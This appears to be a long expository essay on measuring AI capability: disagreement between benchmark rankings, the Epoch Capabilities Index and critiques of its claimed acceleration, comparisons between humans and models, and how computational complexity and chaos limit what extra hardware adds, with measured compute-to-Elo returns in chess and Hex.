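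Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much an examiner could alter the overall ranking through such changes without altering the order of models on any single task. In their method, the examiner replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same factor, which reduces the task's weight in the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of changes that reversed the most pairs of models in the overall ranking. They also scored each benchmark's diversity, from 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically to 1 if the rankings look random.

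Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity and the share of reversed model pairs correlated at 0.96. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst reweighting reversed 11% of pairs. OpenLLM, which combined six tasks ranging from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst reweighting reversed 54%. These worst cases allow a task to keep as little as 1% of its correct answers. For OpenLLM, Zhang and Hardt also used only the top 100 of thousands of models, which narrows the gaps between them. But even when every task kept at least half its correct answers, 13% of pairs were reversed, and one model moved by 45% of the length of the table.

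When a benchmark ranks models by counting wins instead of averaging scores, adding other models can change the order of the existing ones, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on eleven such benchmarks and added weaker models. On more than half of the benchmarks, this could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

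Adding tasks helps if the examiner draws them at random from a fixed population. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for learning from tables that contain text, proves that with such sampling, the expected disagreement with the ranking over the whole population shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows. But that ranking still depends on the population. A thousand randomly chosen accounting problems would show who is best at accounting, but the examiner would still have to decide how much accounting matters.

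Benchmarks disagree partly because models have been prepared unequally for them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that developers use what they know about benchmark tasks when they train a model. This distorts comparisons with models that have had less of this training, though it isn't cheating, since the model doesn't see the test questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave all 61 of their models the same extra training on each benchmark's practice questions before testing them, which produced 1,464 specially trained versions.

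They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs on average before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Agreement between NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, and the other benchmarks was poor at 0.23 and rose to 0.74. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Agreement with rankings by log-perplexity also rose.

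Part of this agreement comes from the range of models, since the largest had about 200 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest, and larger models tend to score higher on every benchmark. But the range was the same before the extra training, so it can't explain the increase in agreement. A more serious limit is that no model had more than 14 billion parameters, and outsiders often can't retrain the leading commercial models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly avoids the need for practice questions by training models without them, and this training also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

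Preparing the models equally also changes what the ranking measures, from how good each model is now to how good it could become. A company that wants to adapt a model to its own work may care most about that potential. Someone who wants to use a model today cares about its current ability, including the effect of any practice it has already had, so the original disagreement between benchmarks is useful to them.

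### Building one index from many tests

Comparing models across years is harder, because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%, and most early models would score close to zero on its replacements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together. The method is a form of *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI updates as new results come in.

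The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. If α is 2, one unit is enough for 88%.

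This makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easier one, and model Y scores 50% on the harder one. A third model scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. Its capability must be one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the harder one's, so the two difficulties are two units apart. Y is therefore two units more capable than X.

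With real data, such chains of comparisons don't agree exactly. A program therefore starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for large values. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Equal steps on this scale don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability.

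Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 possible, even after leaving out models with three or fewer scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula still explained 81% of the variance on average. Its errors were partly systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham found a second dimension in nearly the same data and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

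The weights in this index come from the fitting procedure, not from anyone's choice. A small change in C changes the predicted score by α × score × (1 − score) times that amount. This multiplier is α/4 at a score of 50%, but only about α/100 at 99%. A model's estimated capability therefore depends most on benchmarks with steep slopes where it gets middling scores, and little on ones it has nearly mastered, so the index weights tasks differently for weak and strong models. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions haven't changed.

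*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that Epoch can combine many kinds of benchmark because it doesn't tie its units to anything outside the tests, but this also makes the result harder to interpret.

### Did newer tests tilt the index?

According to Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that, or 1.95 times as fast. The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, may not explain the acceleration, because the best-fitting date is several months before these models became common. The acceleration could also be a false alarm. When Ho and colleagues tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average.

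A critic of the index suggested a different explanation in 2026. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, and most of them covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks at which reasoning models are strongest. If models gain two points a year on reasoning tasks and one point a year on everything else, a suite with one quarter reasoning tasks shows a gain of 1.25 points a year, and a suite with three quarters shows 1.75. Changing from the first mix to the second makes progress seem to speed up by 40%, although the models are improving at the same rate as before.

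Sparse data expose the index to the same problem, even though it is not a simple average. Old models have mostly been tested on old benchmarks and new models on new ones, so the two ends of the scale are based on different kinds of task. The critic found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty for large values. The new benchmarks would be expected to have steeper slopes if they measure the skills that separate recent models, but slopes can also be steep for other reasons, such as a benchmark's questions all being about equally difficult.

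Epoch checked the acceleration against three other measures. It appeared in a subset of mathematics benchmarks and in *time horizons*, which measure AI by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete. It did not appear in WeirdML, a single machine-learning benchmark. Ho and colleagues also cite a separate finding that the doubling time for time horizons fell from seven months to four in 2024.

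The critic replies that the checks that found an acceleration share the index's weakness. Only one of the four mathematics benchmarks is older than 2024, and it has a shallower slope than the rest. The time-horizon tests combine a set of very short coding tasks with a set of longer ones, which seem to separate models more sharply. Progress could then appear to accelerate when models move from the short tasks to the longer ones.

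The mathematics check is still useful because a shift from other subjects towards mathematics can't explain an acceleration within mathematics. But reasoning models should gain most in mathematics, so the check can't show that progress sped up across a wider range of tasks. WeirdML avoids the problem of a changing mix of tasks and shows no acceleration, but it is only one benchmark. The evidence for faster progress is therefore better for mathematics and software than for tasks in general. A stronger test would run models from before and after 2024 on one broad suite, with some questions easy enough for the oldest models and others hard enough for the newest.

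Changing the mix of benchmarks can also reorder models released in the same month. Adding difficult coding benchmarks raises the models that are best at coding, while adding image benchmarks raises others. Ho and colleagues put the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other, which is less than five months of progress at their estimated average rate of 0.55 units a year. The index can separate models released years apart much more reliably than it can order those ten.

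### People and machines on the same tests

The choice of tasks matters even more when those being compared are as different as people and language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy but AI models sometimes get wrong. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

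The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Occasional random errors would produce much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The weaker models' scores fell much further. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

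Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains questions that most people find very hard. Specialists wrote questions in more than 100 subjects, and the organisers automatically rejected any that the AI models of the time could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and 2,500 were used in the exam. OpenAI's o1 had the best score at launch, 8.3%. By February 2026 the best score was 48.4%, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields.

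Whether 48.4% is better than human depends on which humans the model is compared with. An expert who scored 90% in one of 100 equally weighted subjects and 5% in each of the others would score about 6% overall. The best model would score far higher than any one such expert, but a team with one expert per subject would score 90%.

Both exams also select questions by how AI models do on them, so their raw scores can't show how people and machines compare in general. This selection largely explains the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam at launch. The same kind of selection favours people on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception that uses only questions that ordinary people could answer reliably and that challenged AI models. *HumanSightBench* states that choosing questions that challenge models does not establish what counts as human-level performance.

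But the two exams show that people and models find different things hard. This is why one general factor can rank people and a different one can rank models, while neither can rank people and models together. The invented scores below show how this can happen.

| Contestant | Proof test | Picture test |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Person 2 | 20 | 94 |
| Person 3 | 30 | 98 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 |
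| Model 2 | 75 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 60 |

Within each group, the two tests correlate perfectly and each contestant dominates the one above, so any weighting that counts both tests gives the same order of people and the same order of models. But in any pairing of a person with a model, neither dominates the other. Across all six contestants, the correlation between the tests is −0.81. If the picture test counts for less than 34% of the total, every model ranks above every person. If it counts for more than 73%, every person ranks above every model. Between those figures, the two groups overlap. The order within each group gives no reason to prefer one of these weightings to another.

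People have similar brains, and nearly all of them grow up seeing and handling objects. Developers build language models in similar ways and train them on overlapping collections of text. These similarities within each group help explain why each can have a strong general factor of its own, but they give no reason to expect the two factors to match.

Item response theory can't fix this on its own, because the formula gives each test a single difficulty for everyone who takes it. In the example, people find the picture test much easier than the proof test, and models find it harder. A fit to all six contestants would set each test's difficulty somewhere between its difficulty for people and its difficulty for models, and so predict both groups badly. Comparing results question by question can reveal the problem. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, gave 60 of its questions to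 30 adults and separated the questions that were easy for people but hard for models from those that were hard for both. An examiner could build a common scale from only the questions whose difficulty is similar for people and models, but this would leave out the abilities on which they differ most.

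## Why some problems repay more hardware so poorly

Suppose two contestants run the same program, but one has a computer 1,000 times as fast. The faster contestant can do everything the slower one can in the same time, so it ranks at least as high however the tasks are weighted. The weighting still affects the size of the gap, because extra speed helps far more on some tasks than on others.

### What 1,000 times the hardware adds

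Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of names on a list or switches on a panel. Finding one name on an unsorted list takes about n steps, so 1,000 times the hardware can search a list 1,000 times as long in the same time. Comparing every name with every other takes about n² steps, so the same increase handles a list only about 32 times as long, because 32² is roughly 1,000. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2^n steps. Ten more switches mean 1,024 times as many settings, so 1,000 times the hardware adds only about 10 switches, whatever the old limit was.

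In general, if a problem of size n takes f(n) steps, the limit rises from n to m, where f(m) = 1,000 × f(n). The table applies this to a contestant whose old limit is 40 on every task.

| Steps for size n | New limit with 1,000 times the hardware | New limit ÷ old limit | Hardware needed to reach 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 40,000 | 1,000 | 2 times |
| n² | 1,265 | 32 | 4 times |
| n³ | 400 | 10 | 8 times |
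| 2^(n/2) | 60 | 1.5 | 1 million times |
| 2^n | 50 | 1.25 | 1.1 trillion times |

In the last two rows, the compute needed grows *exponentially*, meaning that each fixed increase in problem size multiplies it by a constant factor. A computer that tries a billion settings a second can try every setting of 40 switches in 18 minutes, but it needs 13 days for 50 switches and 37 years for 60.

Hardware has *diminishing returns* on a stated measure when each added unit of compute produces less improvement than the one before. Returns on the last task fall steeply if we measure improvement by the number of switches, since each new switch takes as much extra work as all the earlier ones together. They don't fall at all if we measure it by the number of settings tried.

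### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs face the same kind of growth. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead d half-moves (one player's turn each) means examining about 35^d final positions. That is 1,225 positions for two half-moves and 1.8 billion for six.

Programs avoid most of this work with *alpha-beta pruning*, which never changes the result of the search. Suppose White has already found a move that keeps the game level. The program tries a second move and finds that one of Black's replies wins White's queen. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, since White already has something better. Pruning saves the most work when the program tries the best moves first. In that ideal case, a search of six half-moves examines about 86,000 final positions instead of 1.8 billion. Each extra half-move then multiplies the work by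 about 6 on average, roughly the square root of 35.

A computer k times as fast therefore adds log k / log 6 half-moves. Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a half-move, and 1,000 times the speed adds 3.9, or almost two moves by each side. Pruning cuts the six-half-move search by a factor of about 21,000 without new hardware. Real programs don't order their moves perfectly, but they also skip moves that merely look bad, which reduces the computation for each half-move at some risk of missing a good one.

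### How the mix of tasks sets the gap

Suppose a test suite mixes linear tasks, which take n steps, with exponential ones, which take 2^n. If one mind can reach n = 40 on every task, a mind with 1,000 times the hardware can reach n = 40,000 on the linear tasks but only about n = 50 on the exponential ones. The two would therefore look far apart on a suite of only linear tasks and nearly equal on a suite of only exponential ones.

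On a mixed suite, the gap also depends on how the examiner averages.

| Share of linear tasks | Average of stronger ÷ weaker | Average of weaker ÷ stronger, turned over | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 501 | 2.5 | 35 |
| 90% | 900 | 12 | 512 |

If half the tasks are linear, the stronger mind handles problems 1,000 times as large on that half and 1.25 times as large on the other, so on average it is about 500 times as good. But if the stronger mind is the standard, the weaker one handles problems 0.001 times as large on half the tasks and 0.8 times as large on the rest. These average about 0.4, which makes the stronger mind only 2.5 times as good. The geometric mean makes it 35 times as good whichever mind is the standard, but this doesn't make 35 the true ratio of their intelligence.

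Even the figure of 1.25 depends on the starting point. On an exponential task, the same hardware upgrade can raise a mind's limit from 10 to 20, doubling it, or from 400 to 410, hardly changing it.

Exam marks distort the gap in other ways. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, of sizes 1 to 100, each worth one mark. The weaker mind scores 40 on both the exponential and the linear exam. The stronger one scores 50 on the exponential exam and 100 on the linear exam, where the questions stop far short of its limit of size 40,000. If an exam instead has only exponential questions of sizes 41 to 50, the weaker mind scores zero and the stronger one gets full marks, even though the largest problem it can solve is only 25% larger.

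### What mathematicians have proved

The exponential running times so far belong to particular methods, and somebody may find a faster one. To show that a task itself requires exponential time, one must prove that every possible method does. Mathematicians have proved this for few of the tasks that people care about.

Generalised chess, played on an n-by-n board, is one problem that repays more hardware poorly. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any program that can always tell who wins from any position must sometimes take a number of steps exponential in some power of n. The theorem sets no limit on ordinary chess, because the board is fixed and a gigantic but finite table could hold the best move for every position. The theorem also concerns only perfect play, and leaves open how well a fast program can play with occasional mistakes.

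For most other hard tasks, the evidence is indirect. Theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one.

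A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether the next player in a game of Settlers of Catan can win immediately. NP-hardness links the difficulty of thousands of problems, but doesn't prove that any of them is hard. If P = NP, all the problems in NP have fast algorithms. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), such algorithms would make it trivial to plan global shipping routes, break the best encryption and find proofs of theorems automatically.

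As of 3 December 2026, P versus NP was still open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November 2026, Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. That result concerns calculations built from addition and multiplication, which may be much weaker than ordinary computing.

Resolving whether P equals NP might not settle how much more hardware helps in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing software handles the problems people care about. P ≠ NP also wouldn't prove that any NP problem requires exponential time. The time required could grow as n^(log n), which is faster than any fixed power of n, but at n = 1,000, with base-2 logarithms, it is about 10^30, while 2^n is about 10^301.

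### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026, many theorists filled this gap with an assumption about a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list of three-part conditions, such as "x or y or not z". Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the assumption, called the *exponential time hypothesis*, in 1999. It holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Each 1,000-fold increase in hardware would then raise the ceiling on n by at most about 10/c variables.

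OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in late October 2026 with algorithms that take 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. The O stands for a constant factor, and the rest of the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. For large enough problems, each added variable therefore multiplies the work by a factor closer and closer to 1.

Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm overtakes the best older methods only on impossibly large formulas. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) puts the crossover at about 2^420 conditions, even after Majdoddin's improvements. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also proved that algorithms built on the same plan can't gain an advantage below about 2^6000 variables, however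 much anyone improves their details. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat CDCL, the search method behind practical 3-SAT software. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said almost nobody would notice immediate consequences.

The refutation also covers only some NP-hard problems. For example, it speeds up the search for the largest set of people in a network who don't know each other. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that the refutation isn't known to cover, most of which require the chosen points to form one connected network. The natural way to express "connected" in yes-or-no conditions uses around n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving. According to Computational Complexity, the refutation brings nothing new for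 Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, or for finding the shortest tour of n cities. The best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and 2^n for the shortest tour, so 1,000 times the hardware can handle about 20 more numbers or 10 more cities.

Theorists can replace the hypothesis with a slightly weaker one. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they show is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. This rules out 2^(n^0.99), for instance, but allows the new algorithms. Many of the old conclusions still hold, with slightly smaller exponents. The gain from more hardware hardly changes either. Even if an algorithm took only 2^(n^0.9) steps, which the new hypothesis rules out, 1,000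 times the hardware would take a contestant from 40 variables to 56 instead of 50.

NP-hard problems can still differ greatly in how much they gain from more hardware. For finding the shortest tour of n cities on a flat map, the old hypothesis ruled out only methods that take substantially fewer than 2^(√n) steps, and the replacement rules out methods that take 2^(n^0.49) steps. If a method takes 2^(√n) steps, a computer that can handle 1,600 cities could handle about 2,500 with 1,000 times the hardware.

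AI has also sped up the solution of some problems that were already fast to solve. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that its running time of about n² was essentially the best possible, until an algorithm from Anthropic reduced it to n^1.9992. With 1,000 times the hardware, the list can now grow 31.7-fold instead of 31.6-fold.

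### Limits on approximate answers

An approximate answer is often good enough. Max Cut, for example, is the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random split puts half the links between the groups on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that, on any network, achieves on average at least 87.8% of the best possible number. It uses semidefinite programming to solve an easier geometric version of the problem, then converts the answer into a split.

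Whether anyone could improve that guarantee depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns equations such as x − y = 3, in clock arithmetic with a large prime number of hours. If all the equations can hold at once, they are easy to solve, because choosing a value for one variable lets you work out the others one equation at a time. If a few equations are wrong, this method carries their errors over to other variables. Khot conjectured that even when some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard.

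On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains in *Podcast about the Topic* that the result makes even slightly beating semidefinite programming NP-hard for many optimisation problems. For Max Cut, beating the 87.8% guarantee by any fixed margin is therefore NP-hard. OpenAI also released direct proofs for Max Cut and a broad family of similar problems, so these limits don't depend on the Unique Games proof alone.

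Problems differ in how close a fast method can get to the best answer. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora showed how to find, in polynomial time, a tour of cities on a flat map that is within any chosen percentage of the shortest. The Closest Vector Problem, which asks for the point of a many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target, is at the other extreme. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reports an AI result that it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

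These limits assume that P ≠ NP and apply to guarantees that hold for every input. A method that guarantees only 87.8% may do much better on real networks.

### Predicting chaotic systems

Weather forecasts run into a different obstacle. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. If e is the starting error, E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, and errors double every T days, then the forecast lasts

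T × log₂(E / e) days.

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100 times its starting value. The forecast then lasts 13.3 days. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the instruments adds 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, so a forecaster with instruments 1,000 times as precise can see about 33 days ahead instead of 13.

Weather forecasters are limited by missing information, not by the exponential growth in computation described earlier. Simulating 20 days of weather takes only about twice as many steps as simulating 10. A faster computer with the same measurements reaches the same wrong answer sooner. Better statistics can extract more from the measurements, but no algorithm can recover information they don't contain.

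More hardware does help when a coarse simulation limits the forecast. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid, and halving both the time step and the grid spacing in all three dimensions multiplies the calculations by 16. At that rate, 1,000 times the hardware allows a grid about 5.6 times finer. If the starting error shrinks in proportion, the forecast stays useful for about five days longer.

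The formula may even overstate the gain, because it assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If the first halving of the starting error added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together would add no more than four days.

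### From hard problems to weak AI

Some sceptics have argued that computational complexity limits AI. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential improvements in computers are not enough for some problems. If hardware speed doubles every two years and a task takes 2^n steps, the largest n that can be handled in a fixed time grows by only one every two years. Trying every order in which to visit n cities takes n! steps, so going from 40 cities to 41 multiplies the work by 41, and hardware needs nearly 11 years of doubling to make up the difference. No amount of hardware can solve undecidable problems, such as telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

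Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, whereas AI often relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that work in practice. But he argued that heuristics also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems. The Unique Games proof further supports this claim, provided that P ≠ NP.

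The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger argument in his essays, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern breaks it into steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, and anyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes. Even the best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slightly greater rewards it earns make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these steps but finds each of them doubtful or false.

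NP-hard problems are often easy in practice. Gwern cites a planning program, described in 2012, that solved a satellite problem with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds, without ever having to undo a guess. Trying every combination of values would have taken 2^(20 million) steps, but the problem had enough structure for the program to avoid nearly all of them.

Approximation also works better than you might expect from the worst-case limits. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. The largest tour that Gwern lists as solved exactly has 85,900 cities. For most travellers, a tour 0.05% too long would be as good as the shortest one.

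Encryption is a harder case for Gwern's side, because its designers choose problems with as little usable structure as they can. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^128 attempts, and with 1,000 times the hardware this still takes as long as trying every 118-bit key did before. But an attacker can solve a different problem instead. Gwern points to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe how America's National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, exploited software bugs and stole keys. Similarly, a warehouse owner whose robots see poorly can paint lines on the floor to guide them. Some unpredictable processes may also be easier to control than to forecast.

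Fortnow has come to a similar view of what faster algorithms would add. In November 2026, he wrote that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, for which we still need P = NP.

Gwern's appeal to more hardware is less convincing. Naam had argued that if designing intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since √2 is about 70% of 2. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent, and that Naam wrongly assumes a fixed amount of computing power. More computing power does help when a task takes n² steps, because a million times the hardware can handle an n 1,000 times larger. But when a task takes 2^n steps, a million times the hardware adds only about 20 to n.

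Better methods can accomplish what hardware can't, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess. Walsh similarly says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. If he is right, large differences between minds come mainly from their methods. The scaling arithmetic compares two contestants running the same program, so it sets no limit on those differences and gives little reason to think that a mind with better methods would be only slightly ahead of people.

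Rewards needn't be proportional to problem size either. Suppose a delivery company has revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million. Better routes that cut its costs by 1% would raise its profit by almost a third. Advantages also compound over long sequences of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without an error, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time has less than a 2% chance.

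An agent can win a contest without playing perfectly, as long as it makes fewer mistakes than its rivals. This is why programs beat the best people at chess and Go, even though both games are hard in the sense of complexity theory. Gwern uses *Elo ratings*, in which a player rated d points higher than an opponent is expected to score a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the game points. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, a difference of 476, so Komodo would be expected to score 94% against him. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

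But in many jobs, unlike in contests, a small lead earns only a little more. A company that pays for each delivery planned will pay about 1.25 times as much for a program that plans 1.25 times as many. If several companies instead bid for one contract and only the best plan wins, the same lead could be worth the whole contract.

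## Measured returns to computing power in games, weather and protein folding

A game's branching factor determines how much work it takes to look one half-move further ahead, but not how many more games the extra depth will win. Researchers have measured this by running the same program with different amounts of compute and comparing the results.

### Chess programs against themselves

The computer scientist Ken Thompson published the first such experiments in the early 1980s. He used Belle, the Bell Labs machine that became the first computer to earn the title of chess master, as IEEE Spectrum recounts in *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. Thompson had two copies of Belle play each other, with the only difference being that one searched a half-move deeper. The copy that looked four half-moves ahead took 16 of 20 points from the one that looked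 three ahead. At depths of three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added 246 Elo on average. In a second experiment, with depths of four to nine, it added 217. If an extra half-move takes about six times the work, these gains equal about 85 to 95 Elo for each doubling of compute.

Belle's results showed little sign of the diminishing returns to search depth that most people expected. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed seven such experiments and concluded that none had enough games per match to measure the gains reliably. For example, Belle searching five half-moves ahead beat Belle searching four by 14.5 points to 5.5. By Heinz's method, the 95% confidence interval for the deeper version's advantage runs from about 20 to about 430 Elo.

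Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match, and then played 14,650 games between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6. Searching six half-moves ahead instead of five added 159 Elo, while searching twelve instead of eleven added only 84. The deeper-searching copy lost about 11% of its games at most depths, but its share of wins fell from 56% to 36% as more games ended in draws. In *Self-Play*, Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for diminishing returns than Heinz first thought.

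Chess programs also gain less from doubling their thinking time when they already have more of it. *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, analyses eight successive doublings for the program Komodo. The first added 144 Elo and the eighth added 51. *Useful data*, a collection of test results for the program Stockfish, includes a match between a copy with one minute per game and a copy with eight. The copy with eight minutes was 218 Elo stronger, or 73 per doubling. A pair of matches implies that the same eightfold increase from ten seconds per game adds about 393 Elo, or 131 per doubling.

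A different experiment runs a modern program on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that Stockfish could match the champion Garry Kasparov on a 486 home computer of the kind available in 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer. In the reverse experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, an old program, Rebel 6, lost all 1,000 of its games to Stockfish on a modern machine. This shows that new hardware alone didn't make Rebel competitive, although the size of the gap can't be determined from a result in which one side lost every game.

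As the returns to hardware shrink, it also takes more hardware to match a better method. In one set of tests, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 165 Elo in ten-second games and by 164 in one-minute games. To play as well as version 17, version 14 needed about 6 times the thinking time in the ten-second games and about 16 times in the one-minute games, because each doubling of time added less Elo in the longer games.

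### Training and thinking in Hex

Traditional chess programs use nearly all their compute while playing. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero also use a great deal beforehand. They play millions of games against themselves and train a neural network on the results, which then guides the search for good moves.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo on every board size, or about 150 per doubling. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

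The gains in Hex stayed about the same size until the agents neared perfect play and then stopped, whereas in chess they tapered off gradually. A larger board moved the whole curve to the right, and each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Even with learning, the compute required therefore grew exponentially with the size of the board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found a similar relation between compute and Elo in Connect Four and Pentago.

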